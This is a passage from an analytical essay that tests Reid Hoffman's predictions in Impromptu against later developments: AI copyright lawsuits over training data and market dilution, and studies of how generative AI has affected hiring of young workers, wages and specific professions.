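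That disagreement is now at the center of a much larger case in New York, where newspapers, publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that outside groups have filed 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss market dilution. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre novelists would worry more about substitution on Amazon as the models improved. On the other side, Authors Alliance, a group that favors broad fair use, called dilution "ordinary competition." The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that if readers choose AI-assisted romances over *Bridgerton*, its author has no right to keep those books off the market.

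The objection to dilution is good in principle, because copyright protects what an author wrote and has never protected the author from rivals. Dilution is also hard to prove. Lost commissions on Upwork don't show that any particular book sold fewer copies, and a model trained without that book would probably have flooded the market just as well. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is more useful to authors on this point, because the imitations became convincing only after the model had trained on the specific author's works.

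Rightsholders' second argument about harm is that developers could have paid for licenses. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, told the New York court that "robust licensing markets" for AI training already exist. Developers answer that this argument is circular, because a copyright owner loses a license fee only if the law required a license.

### The first appeal ruling, and what licenses pay

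The first US appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to develop a rival legal search tool. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads the ruling as a bad sign for AI companies. But the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross also competed directly with the company whose material it used, and that harm is easier to see than dilution. The ruling doesn't bind the courts in California or New York.

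Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors in the Meta case asked Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal. He has set a trial for May 3, 2027, in a related suit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) describes that trial as the first of Meta over pirated books.

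Some AI companies have chosen to pay for licenses. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million over five years, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Also in 2024, HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book, half of a $5,000 fee, for a three-year license to an AI company. The buyer was reportedly Microsoft, where Hoffman was a director. For most writers, $2,500 is welcome but won't replace the income from a lost client, and large publishers can strike such deals much more easily than freelance illustrators can.

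Ortiz is still waiting for a ruling on fair use. She and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, two months before *Impromptu* came out. The case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, now also covers the AI company Runway. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the judge will hear arguments on September 29, 2027, about whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether he can decide it without a trial. He has not set a trial date.

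## Whether higher output cost people their jobs

On pages 124 and 125 of *Impromptu*, Hoffman discusses business development representatives, the junior salespeople who look for customers by phone and email. He expects AI to give them more information about the people they call, so each gets more done. He also expects companies to employ fewer of them, "because buyers only have so much money."

His argument extends to any trade if it includes the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 15%, as in the customer support study, and prices fall in proportion, by about 13%. Customers then buy 1.15^e times as much. Each worker produces 1.15 times as much, so the number of workers needed changes by a factor of 1.15^e ÷ 1.15, or 1.15^(e−1).

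Prices may fall by less than that, because employers keep part of the saving or because wages are only a small part of their costs. The table compares the full price cut with a cut of 5%:

| Demand elasticity (e) | Change in jobs if prices fall 13% | Change in jobs if prices fall 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13% | −13% |
| 0.5 | −7% | −11% |
| 1 | 0 | −8% |
| 1.5 | +7% | −6% |

In the book, Hoffman's forecast for sales implies an e near zero, but his forecast on the Fortune podcast implies an e of 1 or higher. He also said on the podcast that companies would keep a tenth of their customer service staff, which is what the formula gives for a tenfold gain and an e of zero.

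The formula also assumes that quality, working hours and customers' incomes stay the same, that the AI costs nothing, and that e is the same at every price. Above all, it assumes that each unit of output still takes some of a worker's time. If AI does the whole job, customers could buy ten times as much and the trade could still employ nobody. The formula gives only a total, so it doesn't show which workers lose their jobs. So far the losses have fallen mostly on young workers.

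### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed US evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

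They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. (Firms that stayed in the data for the whole period grew faster than the national average, so both figures are probably a little flattering.)

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

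Employers were hiring fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI, which is harder to notice than a layoff. Young workers already in those jobs weren't leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested something close to Hoffman's distinction between amplifying and replacing. They matched occupations to Anthropic's data on whether people use its model Claude to automate a task or to get help with it. In occupations where automation was more common by one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations), employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more. They found no such drop in occupations where getting help was more common, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there.

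This supports Hoffman's thesis, but it doesn't show that choosing to use AI as a copilot protects anyone's job. Some occupations may have tasks that are hard to hand over completely, in which case the nature of the work explains both how people use Claude and why the jobs survived. The data also describe only how Claude's users work, and their employers may plan to use AI differently.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and a slump that began early

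Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the 19% without claiming that AI caused it. The most serious challenge to an AI explanation is timing. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues used monthly US unemployment insurance claims to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to be claiming benefits. In exposed occupations, that likelihood began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and leveled off after the release.

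The rise closely followed interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began to raise in March 2022. Once Frank and colleagues accounted for interest rates, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. They also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier ones to enter exposed jobs. This gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. Employers may have been cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

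Brynjolfsson and colleagues have two replies. First, comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes their estimate of young workers' losses. The gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI is 17.8 percentage points instead of 17.9. However, their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

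Their second reply is more convincing. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations did boom during the pandemic compared with other occupations, but by November 2022 it had fallen back to roughly its position in 2018 and 2019. A correction alone should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years, during which interest rates stopped rising and then fell.

The two studies also measure different things. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so claims would miss much of a hiring slowdown. The LinkedIn profiles cover new graduates, but they record job starts only until December 2024, when AI was much weaker.

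Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap for young workers shrinks from 18 points to 9 and is only marginally significant. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case this comparison removes part of AI's real effect.

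Other data suggest that the trouble isn't confined to graduates. The latest version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) covers early 2023 to the first half of 2026. For each standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure to AI, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%, and by about 10% among those without a college degree.

The payroll records probably exaggerate the national decline, because they include too many large firms and miss most start-ups. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations was 13% in the ADP payroll data but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance.

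AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in exposed occupations, more since 2024 than before. But 19% is too high an estimate of AI's effect on young workers across the country.

### Jobs that nobody advertised

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the missing jobs are due to companies not hiring, rather than to layoffs.

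The 1.5 million figure is measured against a trend line, so it would change if the line started in a different year. The report also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. Its findings on hiring agree with the payroll study's. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, the share barely changed.

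Many young people may be missing out, but Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment. They used a monthly government survey to compare June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, measuring recent graduates' unemployment against that of older graduates and that of young people who hadn't been to college. Adding people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result.

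This is reassuring about unemployment, but it shows little about what kind of work graduates found. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop counts as employed. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* also found no rise in unemployment among young workers in shrinking occupations, and interprets this as a sign that fewer people are entering them.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish surveys about chatbots to government records of what people earn. Frank and colleagues describe a second wave of Danish data in which nearly everyone at workplaces that supported chatbots used them, yet the chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings. Users and non-users earned different amounts, but the difference existed before ChatGPT. This is strong evidence that AI has not quickly made its users richer or poorer. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because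 comparing users' pay with non-users' can miss people who were never hired.

US pay shows a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries changed by similar amounts in more and less exposed occupations, even for young workers. Their figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed jobs.

### The professions Hoffman named

Hoffman forecast on a podcast that customer support would lose a substantial number of jobs, and the direction is right so far. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* finds that the jobs disappearing for young workers are mostly clerical and customer-facing ones that involve a lot of routine information handling. But total employment in all exposed occupations fell by only about 2%, which could be chance. Hoffman also imagined a tenfold gain in productivity, while the customer support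 study found a gain of 15%.

Hoffman predicted fewer salespeople, each producing more and probably earning more. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey, also projects a decline in retail and sales jobs over the next decade. But that category includes shop assistants as well as the salespeople Hoffman had in mind, and another forecast isn't evidence that his was right. The slowdown in entry-level hiring is more relevant, because many sales careers start in business development. Testing his prediction about pay would require data on commissions, which the payroll study doesn't have.

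**Management consulting.** Hoffman wrote on page 129 that firms can't pay young analysts to "turn the crank" and then charge clients ten times their salary. Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025) reported that entry-level consulting jobs fell from 41% to 26%, apparently as a share of all consulting jobs on offer. That fits his forecast, though a falling share can also mean that firms are looking for more experienced people. Overall demand for professional services doesn't look weak. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reported that professional services and finance led a rise in US job openings in October 2026, though hiring held steady.

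**Law.** Hoffman thought AI could match people at the document work of clerks and paralegals, but he separated this from lawyers' work in court. Exposure ratings are consistent with that distinction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the office jobs with relatively low exposure, while Frank and colleagues rate legal occupations as a group as highly exposed. Unemployment risk in legal occupations rose, but the rise began before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence that AI replaced paralegals.

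**Journalism.** On page 90, Hoffman argued that the threat of mass disinformation made journalism jobs much less likely to be eliminated. But even if people need reliable reporting more than ever, that need creates jobs only if readers, advertisers or donors pay for it. Newsrooms were cutting staff long before ChatGPT, as advertising moved online, so further cuts wouldn't by themselves prove him wrong.

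### How will the next partners learn?

Hoffman saw a problem with fewer junior jobs. On page 129, he asks how the next generation of partners will learn their craft if consulting firms stop hiring "armies of bright young university and B-school graduates." He puts the question to GPT-4 and gets back suggestions for simulations, virtual coaching and mentorship programs. He likes the simulations and thinks AI can perhaps help, though he says the idea "may take some refinement."

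The customer support study is some evidence for Hoffman's view, because AI seems to have helped new agents learn the job faster. But those agents had already been hired and were practicing on real customers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and courses, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and from working with experienced colleagues. In the payroll data, entry-level jobs grew more slowly in occupations that depend more on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that depend more on tacit knowledge. If AI is the reason, it is making experience more valuable while removing some of the jobs in which people get it.

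No single firm has much reason to hire and train more juniors. Training one costs money for years, and a competitor can then hire that person away. A firm that takes on fewer juniors saves money now and can hope to recruit experienced people later, but that stops working if every firm does the same. Simulations would make training cheaper, but someone would still have to employ the trainees.

### New jobs

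Hoffman also expected AI to create jobs, as earlier technologies had. A survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned from the polling company YouGov, offers some early support. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% of the workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% said they had gotten a job that didn't exist before AI, such as labeling data for it, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion.

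In a sample of that size, 3% is about 38 people and 6% about 75, so the two-to-one ratio is rough. A larger problem is that the survey misses jobs that employers never advertised, since nobody can report losing them, and the evidence is strongest for this kind of loss. The survey also doesn't show how long the new jobs will last or how well they pay.

AI can also create ordinary jobs by making an industry's products cheaper, as in the bottom row of the table. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Johnston and Makridis, which found that employment and total wages were higher, on average, in sectors more exposed to AI, but fell where AI substituted more directly for workers. This is roughly the pattern to expect if demand is elastic in some sectors and AI does whole tasks in others.

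Much of the job growth elsewhere has little to do with AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment has grown more among young home health aides than among older ones since 2022, and their work is physical and personal. It is an alternative for young people who can't find office jobs.

Ramírez and colleagues expect the US economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They also estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) in declining occupations may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Most of the growing jobs would pay better than the declining ones, which are mostly badly paid, so people who lose work often wouldn't qualify for the new jobs. Hoffman's forecast could therefore be right about the economy as a whole even if millions of workers fare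 badly.

### What Hoffman says now

On page 112 of *Impromptu*, Hoffman advised people worried about their careers to ask, "What could possibly go right?" He and Greg Beato reused the question in the subtitle of their book *Superagency* (2025). There they describe large-scale job loss as one of the main worries of people they call Gloomers. Hoffman counts himself among the Bloomers, who are optimistic about AI but think society should steer it.

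By September 2026, Hoffman was focusing more on what could go wrong. His *AI for All Americans* (2026) criticizes extreme supporters of faster AI development for offering "little to a worker displaced in 2027" or to graduates entering an unforgiving economy. He writes that tech leaders who warn that AI may take people's jobs "cannot then ask the public to welcome AI on faith." He wants companies and governments to negotiate how ordinary Americans will benefit, and he considers the next 36 months crucial.

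The mention of displaced workers is consistent with Hoffman's 2023 prediction that AI would eliminate some jobs. What he expects of individuals and companies is the main change. *Impromptu* called for retraining and safety nets, but most of its career advice told individuals to adapt and learn the tools. In the essay, he argues that the public has a right to demand something in return and that companies have to provide it.

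Hoffman remains an optimist and still opposes slowing down. On December 7, 2026, he told a *Fortune* conference that a slowdown wouldn't make the future easier to predict, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*. When asked there about 2029, he said, "Well, it'll be chaotic," though in 2023 he had predicted what every professional would be using within two to five years.
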